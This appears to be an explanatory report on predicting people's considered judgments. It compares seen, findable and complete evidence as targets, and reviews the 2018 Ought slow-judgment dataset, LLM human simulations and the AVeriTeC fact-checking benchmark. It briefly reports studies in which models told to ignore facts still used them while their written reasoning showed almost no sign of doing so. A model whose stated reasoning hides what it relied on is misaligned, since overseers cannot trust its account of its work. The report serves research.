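# Which evidence should a model assume when it predicts a person's considered judgment?

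## Three bodies of evidence a considered judgment could rest on

A considered judgment is one a person reaches after taking time to reason and look for evidence. Examples include a juror's vote at the end of a criminal trial and a doctor's advice after a thorough examination. People can make only a limited number of these judgments, and since about 2017 machine-learning researchers have tried to predict them instead. In this report, the deliberator is the person who reaches the judgment, and the predictor is the model that estimates it. A predictor with search tools can also look for its own documents, which engineers call retrieval.

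*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) separates fast judgments, which take roughly half a minute or less, from slow ones, which may involve long reasoning, research and discussion with other people. The two often disagree. For example, a video lecture can look useful at first glance but turn out to be full of errors once somebody checks its sources. Clicks and likes mostly record fast judgments. The paper also connects the problem to AI safety, arguing that a system that imitates human decisions is promising only if it imitates deliberate ones.

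Models are trained and tested on labels, the recorded judgments that count as correct answers. A single slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that worked with Evans's group at Oxford. The project therefore collects many quick judgments and fewer slow ones. It uses the quick ones as noisy labels, but the algorithm still aims to predict the slow ones.

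*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of lecture slides by Evans, gives an invented example. Alice reads Mitt Romney's statement that he cut the size of the state government as governor of Massachusetts. After 20 seconds she puts the chance that it is true at 50%. She says 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine minutes, and 0% at the end of her long research. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether she got there by thinking harder about things she already knew or by coming across new evidence, such as a budget table.

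The formal version of the task also leaves the evidence unspecified. Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u assigns to question q at time t, and they score an algorithm by its mean squared error on the slow judgments. The notation has no variable for evidence. Time is a rough proxy, since a person with six minutes and a search engine will usually have read more than a person with thirty seconds, but two people who each have six minutes can read entirely different pages.

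Let J(q, E) be the probability that the deliberator says yes to question q after reasoning on a body of evidence E. J is specific to one deliberator, with that person's background, values and habits of reasoning, and the function stays the same when E changes. J is a probability because the same person might answer differently on another day, even with the same evidence.

### Information gaps and reasoning gaps

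Suppose Alice would say yes with probability 0.7 based on the pages she has read, and with probability 0.2 if she also read the budget table. That difference is an information gap, because the same person is judging from two bodies of evidence. A reasoning gap is the difference between what she concludes from a body of evidence and what a more careful or capable reasoner would conclude from the same evidence. Giving Alice the table closes the information gap, but if she can't tell nominal from inflation-adjusted spending, the reasoning gap remains.

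Some experimental designs isolate one kind of gap fairly well. In one of the 2018 project's tasks, people judged claims such as "the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles" and weren't allowed to look anything up, so extra time could improve their answers only through recall and arithmetic. The project's other task, on political claims, allowed web searches, so extra time could close gaps of either kind.

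Research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, makes the same distinction. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes some tasks where the debaters have an article that the judge cannot see, and others with no article. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which debate helped judges who lacked the source text, but helped much less consistently when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

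In their own experiment, which withheld no text, strong models debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain. The human gain shouldn't be attributed to better reasoning alone, because a debater that learned more facts in training brings them into the argument, and a lay judge who has never heard of the topic learns them there.

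A cleaner check is to give a human expert exactly the same input as the model. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of the UK Employment Tribunal, does this with a "matched-input human benchmark". The correct labels come from an annotator who had the full judgment text. If the expert and the model both miss the outcome on the same restricted input, missing information is a more likely explanation than poor reasoning.

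### The three targets

A predictor's target is the quantity that designers train it to match and score it against. For a considered judgment, designers can choose from at least three targets, which differ only in the evidence E that goes into J.

**Seen evidence**, E_seen, is what the deliberator actually read, heard or was shown before the verdict. The target J(q, E_seen) has the simplest labels, because the label is the verdict the person gave. Any departure from that verdict is an error, even if it is closer to the truth. Evans and colleagues choose this target explicitly: "We want to predict the slow judgments of an individual (not the ground-truth)." Evans explains in his slides that many important slow judgments depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false. He adds that the supposed truth labels for political claims are themselves expert verdicts, some of them wrong.

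Researchers usually record people's verdicts without recording what they read beforehand, but they can collect both. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked Americans to judge newly published news articles and had some of them search Google first. A browser plug-in logged the top ten results and the pages they visited. Of the people who searched about a false or misleading article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in their results. Searching made people 10.7 percentage points more likely to rate such an article as true. The increase appeared among people whose results contained a fair share of unreliable sites, with no detectable increase among those who got only very reliable results. The researchers warn against reading that comparison as causal, because people's search terms affect the results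 they get. Even so, few if any studies have compared verdicts with the evidence people saw as directly as this one.

**Findable evidence**, E_find, is what a competent deliberator could plausibly have found by a given date with a given amount of effort. J(q, E_find) is defined only once someone has specified the competence, the date and the effort. Designers would have to commission new verdicts to use as labels, because the deliberator may have searched badly or not at all before giving the original one. They could ask people to research the question for an hour with an ordinary search engine, for example, or give the deliberator a dossier compiled by competent searchers. An error is then a departure from what the deliberator would conclude after a proper search, so the person's actual verdict can itself be an error. Findable evidence also varies from search to search. For one article in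 the study by Aslett and colleagues, no query with the plain word "famine" returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those with "engineered famine" did.

**Complete information**, E_full, is all the evidence relevant to the question, whether or not anyone could have gathered it. Some philosophers use the same idealisation when they define a person's good by what that person would want if fully informed. Nobody can observe J(q, E_full) directly, so any label is an approximation. To get one, designers can show the deliberator the most complete evidence available, or wait until more comes out and ask again. On this target, any judgment that differs from the fully informed one is an error, even if the ignorance behind it is excusable.

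J(q, E_full) is the judgment this deliberator would reach with complete information, which can differ from the truth or a specialist's finding. A person who misreads statistics will still misread them after being given every relevant document. Using the truth or a specialist's finding as the label would correct the person's reasoning errors as well as fill in their missing information, so a predictor trained on such labels would no longer be predicting a person's judgment.

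### A document that 40% of searchers find

Suppose a politician claims that spending fell during her term. Most press coverage supports the claim, but one audit report nearly refutes it. Of the deliberators who research the question, 40% find the report. A deliberator who finds it has a 0.1 probability of saying the claim is true, and one who doesn't has a 0.8 probability.

For a deliberator who missed the report, the seen-evidence target is 0.8. With complete information it is 0.1. If the findable-evidence standard is the kind of search that turns up the report 40% of the time, the average over searchers is

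0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

Suppose a predictor finds the report, treats it as true, and outputs 0.1. The table gives the squared error of that prediction and two others against each target.

| Predicted probability of yes | Deliberator missed the report (target 0.8) | Average over searchers (target 0.52) | Complete information (target 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.176 |
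| 0.8 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.49 |

Whether the prediction of 0.1 is perfect or dreadful depends on a choice unrelated to the predictor's skill. The same problem arises in ordinary forecasting. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulates a volatile asset price and compares a statistician who knows the process and reports the true mean with a pessimist who says 0.05 every day. The statistician does much better under squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist does slightly better under absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must name the scoring rule or the target quantity beforehand. Under squared error the best forecast is the mean, so 0.52 is the right number for a searcher about whom the predictor knows nothing else.

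Real labels are either yes (1) or no (0), so even the best forecast has some error. Over many searchers, a constant prediction of 0.52 has an average squared error of about 0.25, and a constant 0.1 has about 0.43. If the predictor had a log showing who had opened the report, it could predict 0.1 for those people and 0.8 for the rest, which would reduce the average squared error to 0.132.

The figure of 0.1 for complete information is correct only if people who missed the report would have reacted to it as the finders did, and they might not have. Finders may already be more sceptical or more practised. Aslett and colleagues found that people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search using a false article's headline or address, which tends to bring up unreliable sites. If the people who missed the report would still say yes with probability 0.3 after reading it, the average with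 complete information is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22, and the finders' verdicts would be poor labels for everyone else.

### What the predictor reads and what the target assumes

The predictor has its own evidence, D, which may include retrieved documents, the deliberator's quick guess and whatever the model learned in training. D need not match E, the evidence assumed in the target. A predictor can read the audit report and still predict the verdict of someone who never saw it, just as a teacher who knows the answer can predict which pupils will get it wrong.

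When there is no record of the seen evidence, the best prediction of the actual verdict is an average over what the person may have seen:

P(yes | D) = Σ P(E_seen = E | D) × J(q, E),

where the sum runs over the possible bodies of evidence E. The first factor is the chance that the person saw E, given everything in D. The second is how this deliberator would take it. For a typical searcher the sum gives 0.52 again. For a hurried one with a 20% chance of finding the report it gives 0.66, and here the best guess at the actual verdict parts company with the findable-evidence standard.

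Under this formula, a predictor that finds the audit report should use it to estimate how likely the deliberator was to find it too (was it on the first page of results, or in an appendix on a government site?) and what the deliberator would have concluded from it. Reading widely still helps, since a predictor that missed the report would predict 0.8 and be off by 0.28 for the average searcher, but the prediction suffers if the model substitutes its own evidence for the deliberator's.

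Search tools can push an AI judge toward the correct answer, which isn't always the one people choose. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI judges web search for picking the more factual of two long answers, one of which contained errors the researchers had planted. With the simplest prompt, agreement with the correct choice rose from 63% to 81%; with a more elaborate prompt, it rose only from 78% to 80%. Human annotators chose correctly about 77% of the time when they picked a side, so a judge that always picked the truthful answer would mispredict roughly 23% of those choices.

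Economists have measured how much a wrong assumption about E can distort an estimate. *What do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2015) estimates the fixed cost of exporting from Chilean firms' decisions about whether to export, without observing what those firms knew about foreign demand. For chemicals sold to Argentina, the estimate was $894,000 if firms foresaw their revenues perfectly and $594,000 if they relied on only three known variables. Assuming only that firms knew at least those three variables lowered the estimate to between $270,000 and $298,000, and the data rejected perfect foresight. A predictor trained on actual verdicts under an assumption of complete information risks the same distortion, because ignorance will look like credulity or bias. One assumption is also unlikely to fit everybody. In the journal version, Dickstein and Morales (2018) found that larger firms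 knew more about foreign markets, even markets they had never sold to.

Language models also have trouble keeping D and E apart. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game character who speaks no Spanish, overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror in a warehouse, and then tells a companion about the mirror. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often. When asked, most of those models correctly stated what the character could perceive. Five of six proprietary models rarely made these errors, although changing the input format brought the problem back in two of the six. Giving the model only what the character observed prevented the errors.

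That remedy needs a record of what the person observed, and it cannot remove facts the model learned in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of certain obscure but real products and organisations. In 96 questions to each of two models, the simulated respondents never claimed to know any of them. Yet they rated real items that had favourable facts associated with them 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names. Some of that gap may come from the sound of the names, and there was no human comparison group. Forecasting gives firmer evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models kept 52% of their advantage on questions whose outcomes were in their training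 data, although their written reasoning showed almost no sign of later knowledge.

One proposal uses probabilities instead of simply telling the model to forget a fact. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) sketches a supervisor model that estimates how likely a person of a given background is to know a fact, then uses that probability as the chance of accepting an answer that relies on it. In the audit example, if the supervisor had a 40% chance of letting the report in, the system's answers would average 0.52 over many runs. The idea is still exploratory, and one variant falls back on telling the model not to use the fact, which Li and colleagues found unreliable.

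Even a model that knew exactly what evidence people saw would still have to predict how they responded to it. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built AI agents from the survey records of 498 respondents linked to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's opening opinions or the way those opinions shifted between survey waves. In separate simulated debates on other policy questions, groups of agents reached nearly the same final positions whether or not they could read one another's arguments. A prediction that changes just as much when the evidence is missing is a poor estimate of J(q, E), even if the change of mind looks natural.

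Better records would help with both factors in the sum. Evans and colleagues suggest that future projects record the steps people take as they deliberate, including their web searches. With a full log of what the deliberator read, the sum reduces to a single term, and the predictor only has to estimate the person's reasoning.

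## Predicting volunteers' researched judgments of political claims

In 2018 Ought and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released more than 25,000 probability judgments from over 800 people, along with results from several algorithms for predicting them. The algorithms had to predict the judgment each volunteer gave, right or wrong, which depended on the evidence that volunteer had seen. When the researchers used the correct answer to each question as the prediction, the error was far larger than from guessing 50% every time.

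### How the volunteers reached their verdicts

Evans and colleagues began with a pilot on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but found it hard to design payments that rewarded honest effort. Workers could answer 50% to every question, or look up answers they were supposed to estimate. For the main experiment, the researchers used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. These people were probably keener than the average reader of political news.

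The political claims came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. One was Mark Zaccaria's statement that James Langevin "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants." Volunteers saw each claim with some details about it, a search tool and a countdown bar. They had 30 seconds for a fast judgment, 90 more to revise it into a medium one, and another 360 for the slow one, for a total of eight minutes. They could finish early, so a "slow" judgment on an easy or hopeless question might take less than 30 seconds.

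In the other task, which the researchers call Fermi comparisons, volunteers made back-of-the-envelope estimates, such as the distance from London to Amsterdam. In both tasks, their goal was to get as close as possible to the correct answer, measured by squared error.

| | Political claims | Fermi comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds for the fast judgment, then extra seconds for medium and slow | 30, 90, 360 | 15, 60, 180 |
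| Web search | Yes | No |
| Judgments | 7,974 | 18,577 |
| Volunteers | 594 | 619 |
| Questions | 1,769 | 2,379 |
| Questions per volunteer, mean (median) | 6.4 (5) | 12.9 (5) |

The data are sparse. A third of the Fermi judgments were slow, and if the same share of the political judgments were, each political claim had about 1.5 slow judgments on average.

### The algorithms and their scores

The algorithms had to predict the slow judgments in a test set T, made up of pairs of a question q and a volunteer u. Their score was the mean squared error

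(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²,

where h is the volunteer's judgment, ĥ is the prediction and the 2 marks the slow judgment. For each pair in the test set, the researchers hid the volunteer's medium judgment and, four times out of five, the fast one too. An algorithm therefore had to work mostly from what other people said about the question and what this volunteer said about other questions.

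Most of the baselines came from collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films by finding people with similar tastes. One used the judgments of each volunteer's nearest neighbours, the people who had answered most similarly. Another, singular value decomposition (SVD), represented each person and each question with a few numbers, and two used neural networks. A separate method, hierarchical Bayesian regression, pooled all the judgments on a question and ignored who had made them.

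Two other baselines used the correct answer. "Clairvoyant" predicted that every volunteer would give the correct answer with full confidence, which meant 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. "Clairvoyant Mean" predicted the average response to questions with the same correct answer. The table shows the errors when the training data included all available slow judgments.

| Method | Political claims | Fermi comparisons |
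|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.112 | 0.111 |

### Why the correct answer was a bad prediction

Clairvoyant always outputs the fact-checkers' ruling, so its score of 0.242 for predicting the volunteers' judgments is also the volunteers' score for predicting the ruling. Somebody who answered 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25, so the volunteers did only slightly better than that after up to eight minutes with a search engine.

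They did lean the right way, and the published figures are enough to work out by how much. Let z be the probability a volunteer put on the side that the fact-checkers ruled correct. A volunteer who says 80% about a true claim has a z of 0.8, and so does one who says 20% about a false claim. Clairvoyant's error is the average of (1 − z)², and the error of always guessing 50% is the average of (z − 0.5)². Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.75 − z, so

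0.75 − (average z) = 0.242 − 0.137 = 0.105,

and the average z is 0.645. On average, then, a volunteer put about 65% on the right side. Confident mistakes cost them nearly all of that advantage under squared error.

The error of any fixed prediction is the squared distance between the prediction and 0.645 plus the spread of the volunteers' answers around 0.645. No fixed prediction can remove that spread.

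| Probability predicted for the correct side | Squared distance from 0.645 | Spread of answers | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Clairvoyant) | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.137 |
| 0.645 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Clairvoyant does worse because it predicts far too much confidence from people who are unsure. Clairvoyant Mean also starts from the ruling, but uses it to look up how people usually respond. Its published error of 0.112 is slightly below the 0.116 in the table, perhaps because it could use separate averages for true and false claims.

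A predictor with search tools that gave the truth as its prediction would therefore predict these volunteers' judgments less accurately than a model without access to the claim. If it used the truth as one clue about what people will say, it could beat every ordinary method in the political task. Evans and colleagues interpreted their result similarly, and suggested that a strong language model that could predict the ground truth would improve the ordinary algorithms.

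The truth isn't always the best predictor, though. On Fermi comparisons, the Bayesian regression had an error of 0.098 and Clairvoyant Mean 0.111. The researchers also deleted most of the slow judgments from the training data, to imitate a project that can collect only a few. With slow judgments left for 10% of the question–volunteer pairs, the regression still did best, with an error of 0.107. With 3% left, the best ordinary method was SVD at 0.112, slightly worse than Clairvoyant Mean.

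A likely reason is that other people's answers indicate how difficult a question is. Clairvoyant Mean makes the same prediction for every true comparison, whether it is obvious or misleads almost everybody. The regression could tell these apart if a few other volunteers had already answered. The method may have done better on the Fermi data because those data had nearly eight judgments per question, compared with four and a half for the political claims. The published results include no method that combined the truth with other people's answers, so this project doesn't show how much using both would have reduced the error.

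### Two possible labels for one claim

Each political claim in the dataset comes with a volunteer's verdict and a professional fact-checker's ruling. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues describe the ruling as "just an especially slow judgment of an expert in political fact-checking". They add that one could model it that way, but they didn't try this.

Either the volunteers' researched judgments or the fact-checkers' rulings could serve as the label. If designers choose the rulings, Clairvoyant's error drops from 0.242 to zero without any change to its predictions, and the volunteers' answers become rough evidence of what an expert would decide. Predicting an expert's decision is a reasonable goal for a fact-checking system, but that decision isn't the volunteer's own verdict under complete information. To estimate that verdict, somebody would have to show the volunteers the fact-checker's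 sources and ask them again.

The team also started a third task, which had no such second column. They asked machine-learning researchers how useful a paper was for their own work. Too few volunteers took part, but the team still thought a version of the task was worth doing.

### What went wrong with the dataset

Evans and colleagues say the dataset is unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so there was little effect of deliberation to predict. Differences between volunteers were hard to tell from noise. When the researchers ranked people by Fermi accuracy on half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were equally good.

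With all the slow labels available, the best method on both tasks ignored who was answering. This undercut the main aim, which was to predict individuals. It suggests that the algorithms had learned something about how a typical volunteer answers a given question, but little about how volunteers differ from one another.

The answers also carried little information. People mostly put between 60% and 100% on true statements, a narrow range under squared error. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models the team trained on the wording overfit, learning quirks of the training questions that didn't carry over to new ones. The suggested fixes were more answers per person, practice questions, less ambiguous wording, and tasks where extra research improves answers more steadily. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a later set of slides about the project, has a rueful subtitle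 about spending a million dollars and getting "no conference paper out of it".

### What search logs would make possible

Evans and colleagues recommended keeping records of web searches. Researchers could use these records to train a model separately on which pages a person is likely to reach and on what the person concludes after reading them. They could also find people who missed a page, show it to them, and record their new verdicts.

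For *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues had about 600 American crowd workers judge 120 PolitiFact claims and 60 Australian ones. Ten workers judged each claim on each of three rating scales. They used a search engine that the researchers controlled, which logged their queries and the page each worker chose as justification. It removed pages from the sites that had published the expert rulings so that workers couldn't copy the answers. Nobody chose a result from beyond the first page, and the most common sources were Wikipedia and YouTube.

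The workers agreed with one another very little. Their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, when the researchers averaged ten answers and merged the rating levels, the crowd separated true from false claims fairly well. Predicting the crowd's average is therefore a very different problem from predicting one worker's verdict, even with the same data. The page a worker chose is also an imperfect record of the evidence they saw, because a worker may read four pages and cite one, or decide first and find a citation afterwards.

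A person's search queries are useful evidence even when the pages they saw weren't recorded. In the browser-plug-in experiment by Aslett and colleagues, 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or address returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% of other searches. A model given only the query could make a decent guess at the quality of what the person saw. But the plug-in's logs were incomplete, with data for only 73% of the searchers' evaluations of false articles and 91% of those in the group that did not search, a difference the researchers attributed to technical problems.

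Tools for this kind of recording are still appearing. *SearchLog* (2026) presents a browser extension that records searches in laboratory studies. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes training models on a sequence of traces, such as reworded queries, time spent on a page and whether the person followed through, instead of on one immediate preference label. This approach would suit considered verdicts well, although a long visit to a page may mean that the person was reading carefully or was interrupted.

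### Language models that are too accurate

The language models of 2018 were too weak to determine whether a political claim was true. Current models often can, so a real system could now make Clairvoyant's mistake. Can these models predict the judgments of people who have less information than the models do?

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) gave an early warning that models can make simulated people too accurate. The researchers gave models the names of imaginary participants and had them complete records of four classic experiments. Larger models reproduced the human results better in three of them, including a version of Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth asked ten general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Real people's estimates vary widely, but with the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants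 gave exactly the right figure, even for the melting point of aluminium (660°C).

The researchers named this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. The child correctly calculated that 238,900 miles at 60 miles an hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days. Earlier models in the same family did not show the distortion, so the researchers suspected that the extra training that makes models more truthful was the cause. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* offers some support for this. It reports that models without that training can reproduce false beliefs and wrong methods typical of real people, though they too have trouble suppressing their knowledge.

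Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later experiment to the 2018 political task, in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*. They built 50 AI agents with the ages, education and politics of a real crowd, and had them judge 70 political and social claims from 2022. Each agent picked one web page from a list that human participants had found relevant, read a summary of it and gave a verdict, so the agents drew on roughly the same pool of evidence as the people. The crowd of agents based on Llama 3.1, a small model by current standards, matched the experts' true-or-false ruling on 67 of the 70 claims, compared with 62 for the human crowd.

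The researchers count this as a success because they wanted good fact-checking, but it looks poor as a prediction of people. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.154 among the humans and 0.845 to 0.933 among the agents, depending on the model. Agents that nearly always agree can't all predict people who disagree that much well, whatever profiles the agents are given. The agents' accuracy also hardly changed with the age or politics in their profiles. The study did not compare each agent with the person behind its profile, which would have been the direct test.

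### Limiting what the model can use

School reading tests are a cleaner experiment, because the pupil and the model read the same short text. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils used as the benchmark got 68.7% of the questions right. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly", got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The most capable models were among the least realistic. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

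Since everybody had the same text, most of this difference is a reasoning gap. Balog and Bakken nevertheless narrowed it by taking evidence away. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts, the system deletes the text, and the model answers from its notes. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the distance from the pupils' average score fell from 28.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Keeping random facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the limit itself.

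The method can match how often children fail while poorly predicting which questions they fail. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.895 between two groups of real pupils, but only 0.304 between the pupils and the note-taking version of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Even random guessing reached 0.409, presumably because it does worse on questions with more options, as children do. A variant that let the model look for two facts relevant to each question raised the correlation to about 0.45, but its average score stayed almost 24 points too high. For predicting individual verdicts, knowing which questions people get wrong matters more than knowing how often they are wrong.

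Giving a simulation more detail about a person reduces only some distortions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared simulations built from demographic facts with ones built from long surveys and interviews. The richer material reduced the typical statistical distortion by about half, and the spread of answers, for example, rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%. The richer material had no measurable effect on hyper-rationality, the tendency to play economic games more rationally than people do. Further training on human data didn't fix that either, and tended to make the simulated players too generous instead.

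Models simulate a person more accurately when told how well that person performed. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used a test in which people have one minute to produce words that begin with a given letter, and average about 17. The prompt stated the score of the person being simulated, and 33 of 45 model set-ups kept close to it. The others produced too many words, with OpenAI's o3 off by 35 on average. This shows that most models can limit their output to a person's level when given the score, at least in a simple task. A model predicting considered judgments rarely has such a score, because the person's performance is part of what it must estimate.

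### Testing a current model on the 2018 claims

One could test a current model on the 2018 political claims by scoring its predictions against the volunteers' slow verdicts. But PolitiFact's rulings have been public for years, and one research dataset reprints 12,800 labelled statements, so the model may well have memorized the rulings before it does any searching. A fair comparison would be with Clairvoyant Mean's 0.112, because that method, unlike the ordinary ones, had access to the truth.

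Telling the model to forget the rulings probably wouldn't be enough. In forecasting tests by Li and colleagues, a similar instruction removed 91% of the unfair advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. They suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. Models trained for extended reasoning kept a larger advantage than the others, even though their written reasoning looked slightly cleaner.

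The scoring also has to detect leaks that cancel out when averaged. Lee and colleagues found such leaks when simulated respondents rated products and organisations with bad records that they were supposed never to have heard of. The respondents rated hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points below invented ones on a seven-point safety scale, and disreputable brands 0.63 points above invented ones when asked about buying from them. The average difference across all six subject areas was close to zero.

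The same thing can happen with political claims. If volunteers put 64.5% on the correct side for true and false claims alike, Clairvoyant's predictions are 35.5 points too high on the true claims and 35.5 points too low on the false ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, these errors would cancel out, giving an average signed error of zero. Only checking the true and false claims separately would show that Clairvoyant was predicting the ruling instead of the volunteers' judgments.

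## Fact-checking with evidence published before the claim

To label a claim by findable evidence, someone must decide which pages count before anyone gives a verdict. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried this in *AVeriTeC* with 4,568 real claims, mostly from 2020 and 2021, that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Paid annotators labelled each claim using web pages published before it. The dataset was designed as a benchmark for automated fact-checking systems, but it is also a useful trial of findable evidence as a target, because its labels depend only on evidence the annotators found.

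### How a claim gets its label

The annotators work in stages, and no annotator sees the same claim twice. The first annotator reads a published fact-check, extracts the claim, records who made it and when, and adds any context needed to understand it. For example, the annotator specifies that "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" refers to Nigeria.

A second person, the collector, reads the fact-check too, including its verdict, and breaks the case down into questions and answers. Every answer needs a source. The collector may cite pages that the fact-check links to, but not the fact-check itself or any other fact-checking site. To find other sources, the collector uses a Google search bar that returns only pages dated before the claim. The collector gives a verdict once the answers support one, or after at least ten minutes without finding enough. The possible verdicts are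 "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", and "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking".

A third person, the checker, sees only the claim, its details and the collector's questions and answers. The checker can't search and may add only common knowledge, such as that raindrops are made of water. If the checker and the collector disagree, new annotators repeat both steps. If the new annotators also disagree, the researchers discard the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed the second round.

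The checker is useful because a collector who already knows the ruling may find two weak pages convincing, even if someone who has only those pages would not.

Discarding claims that annotators disagree on makes people look more unanimous than they are. Suppose 70% of careful readers would call a claim refuted, 30% would say there isn't enough evidence, and annotators judge independently. Two annotators agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and when they agree, the label is "refuted" in 0.49/0.58, or 84%, of cases. If a claim is discarded only when annotators disagree in two separate rounds, 1 − 0.42² = 82% of such claims are kept. Each enters the dataset with a single label and no record of the 70/30 split among readers.

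Real annotators aren't independent, since the checker reads only what the collector included, so the true rates will differ, though the direction is clear enough. Dropping disputed claims is reasonable for a fact-checking benchmark, but a predictor of considered verdicts needs to learn that the right answer for this claim is 0.7, and it can't learn that from a dataset that keeps only agreed labels. Designers who reuse the method should keep every verdict, including those on the discarded claims.

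### Evidence that is findable with a hint

AVeriTeC's rules set the date of the search and, loosely, how much effort the searcher makes. The searcher's competence is unusual, because they have read a professional's account of how to settle the question.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked 20 claims by hand to see how much this matters. Google searches based on the claim and on machine-written questions found useful evidence for 9 of them. Searches using the collectors' own questions would have found the right evidence for 16. The sample is small, and a current model would probably do better than the small 2022 model that wrote the questions. Still, some of the evidence behind the labels was easy to find only for someone who knew what to ask, and a person who sees the claim on social media usually doesn't know.

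Later work has kept the hint. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave competitors a ready-made store of web pages for a successor dataset about images. They generated the search queries for the store partly from the human annotators' questions and answers, and added misleading queries to bring in plausible but irrelevant pages. This is a sensible way to make a competition cheap to run and repeatable, but it also guarantees that the store contains the decisive pages, which an ordinary search does not.

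In another way, the collectors had less evidence than the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers had contacted experts or people involved in the story for roughly 30% of AVeriTeC's claims. What those people said may not have appeared on any web page until the fact-check came out, and the collectors couldn't cite the fact-check.

### Two annotators can reach one verdict by different routes

To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators repeat the evidence collection for 100 claims. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chance here means picking each of the four labels equally often, so the annotators chose the same label about 71% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.619 = 0.714). A stricter measure, which accounts for some labels being more common than others, gave 0.503.

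The evidence matched much less well. The two sets of questions and answers scored 0.22 on an automatic measure of similarity in wording, where identical sets would score 1. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one annotator might record that the country ranked ninth out of 53 in Africa, and another that average consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Both are reasonable ways to check the claim. The low score exaggerates the difference, because it also falls when annotators phrase the same fact differently.

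So J(q, E) can be the same for quite different bodies of evidence. Designers of a findable-evidence target can therefore use sets of pages that a competent searcher could plausibly have assembled, without identifying the one correct set. They also need some idea of how often the choice of set changes the verdict.

AVeriTeC gives credit for a verdict only if the system's evidence is similar enough to the collector's. The recommended similarity threshold is 0.25, but two human annotators average 0.22, so a system that searched like a second annotator could score zero on many claims it judged correctly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that their metric penalises other ways of reaching a verdict, and they recommend human evaluation as more reliable. Anyone predicting verdicts should score the verdict separately from the evidence.

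### When "not enough evidence" is the right answer

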